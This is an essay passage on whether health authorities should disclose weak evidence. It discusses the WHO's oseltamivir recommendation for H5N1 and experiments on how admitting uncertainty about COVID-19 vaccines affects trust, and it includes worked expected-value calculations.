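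In 2006, a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended treating H5N1 bird flu patients with the antiviral drug oseltamivir, even though it rated the evidence for the drug "very low". The panel had no trials of any drug in these patients, only small case series, laboratory and animal studies, and good trials in people with seasonal flu, which is a different illness. It made the recommendation strong in part because H5N1 was so severe.

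More than half of the known patients had died, which makes the reasoning easy to follow. Suppose the risk of death is 50%, and there is only one chance in ten that the drug lowers that risk by a fifth. The expected benefit is

0.1 × 0.2 × 50% = 1 percentage point

or one death avoided for every 100 patients, in return for a course of capsules that commonly causes nausea and vomiting. Almost any patient would accept that. The same generosity towards weak evidence gives less for glasses. If there is one chance in ten that they cut infections by a third, and the risk is 3.5% as in the Norwegian trial, about 860 people would have to wear them to prevent one expected infection. Someone who finds glasses no trouble might still do it, but a strong recommendation to everybody would be hard to defend.

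Oseltamivir (Tamiflu) also shows what can happen when an agency doesn't keep the two judgments apart. According to Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, the US Food and Drug Administration made the manufacturer state on the label that the drug had not been proven to reduce flu complications. The CDC, which was not subject to advertising rules, could claim that the drug reduced complications and saved lives. The CDC could have recommended the drug without making that claim.

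Panels can misuse this freedom. A 2016 analysis by Alexander and colleagues found that the World Health Organization often made strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, and that many of these were inconsistent with GRADE's guidance. If panels rate every recommendation as strong regardless of the evidence, readers learn nothing from the rating.

People can sensibly act on weak evidence without having its weakness hidden from them, because the strength of a recommendation is a separate judgment from the quality of the evidence, but this doesn't show that the public will act. The eye-protection infographic put a rating beside the percentages without saying whether anyone should wear goggles, so we can't tell from Schneider and colleagues' results how people would respond to "the evidence is weak, but we strongly recommend this because it is cheap and the disease is dangerous". Adding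 that sentence might avoid much of the drop in intentions, and an experiment could easily test this.

Oxman and colleagues accept that health authorities are sometimes justified in persuading people. Persuasion is harder to justify when the balance of benefits and harms is uncertain, and easier when the danger is great or when people's choices affect others, as with drunk driving. But they argue that authorities should acknowledge important uncertainties even in an emergency. One of their reasons, which doesn't depend on how readers react, is that researchers find it difficult to run a randomised trial of something like school closures if officials have already spoken as though the answer were known. Fretheim led the Norwegian glasses trial, which would have been hard to justify if the authorities had already told the public that glasses worked.

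### When the findings change

Supporters of openness also argue that if a communicator admits the evidence is weak, people should be less shocked when new studies contradict it. Two experiments have tested this with COVID-19 vaccines.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 study in which 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put effectiveness nearer to 40%.

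Before the bad news, the two groups had almost identical trust in the representative and intention to have the vaccine (d = 0.01 for both). Afterwards, trust had fallen in both groups, but it was lower in the group that had heard the confident announcement (d = 0.34). That group's vaccination intentions had also fallen further, although the gap between the groups was not quite significant (d = 0.20, p = 0.07). The new figure of 40% was outside the uncertain announcement's range of 50% to 70%, so that announcement had been wrong too. Participants may have forgiven it because the representative had said there might be things nobody knew yet.

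Dries, McDowell and colleagues (*When evidence changes*, 2024) gave 800 people an invented statement from a public health authority that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. For some, the statement didn't mention uncertainty. Others read that the finding was uncertain, either with no reason given, or because few people had received the vaccine so far, or because the authority had incomplete records of what happened to patients. The last version is close to a statement of evidence quality. Everyone then learned that new data did show a link. Stating uncertainty at the start limited the loss of trust in the authority, and giving a reason did not appear to harm trust.

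Both experiments support the prediction, but they tested it under favourable conditions, because the first statement in both always turned out to be too optimistic. Findings based on weak evidence often turn out to be roughly right, and then people put off by the caveat have missed a benefit and may blame the authority for being timid. A fair test would randomly vary whether the later evidence overturned or confirmed the first statement.

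Batteux and colleagues' confident announcement did more than leave out the quality of the evidence, because it also made a promise and didn't mention what might go wrong. They found no initial disadvantage to admitting uncertainty, but their sample was too small to rule one out. The interval for vaccination intention extends to a difference of about d = 0.2 in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the "low" label on intentions to wear eye protection.

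### The cost of a later loss of trust

In both experiments, participants learned within a single session that the evidence had changed. Real revisions take months, by which time people may have forgotten the caveat or heard dozens of others. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time. The short experiments that Dries and colleagues pooled in their 2026 meta-analysis can't show what happens after years of "low certainty" labels.

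*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, about 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. They were explaining their attitudes in hindsight, and many might have become sceptical anyway.

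The size of this long-term effect could decide the argument about emergencies. In the invented example, admitting weak evidence led to 300 extra expected infections. But there was also a 70% chance that the precaution didn't work, in which case the agency would have to admit its mistake. Suppose a vaccine then arrives that cuts the risk of infection from 10% to 4%, and that the earlier overconfidence has made a share *x* of the million people refuse it. The expected number of extra infections is

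1,000,000 × *x* × 0.06 × 0.70 = 42,000*x*

which reaches 300 when *x* is about 0.7%. A loss of fewer than one person in a hundred would therefore cancel the benefit of keeping quiet. No survey of a few hundred people could reliably detect a loss that small, and neither side has measured it.

Some people defend disclosure whatever the result. Brown and colleagues hold that a fall in compliance would not by itself justify leaving people with false beliefs. Asked whether officials should ever leave out uncertainties to achieve a health outcome, Dries called it "a question of values" and contrasted informing and empowering people with saving lives. Someone who regards being informed as a right would disclose weak evidence even if the calculation favored leaving it out. Someone who judges disclosure only by its effect on infections would want to know *x* before deciding, and might give different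 answers for a patient choosing a headache pill and a passenger deciding whether to wear a mask on a crowded train.
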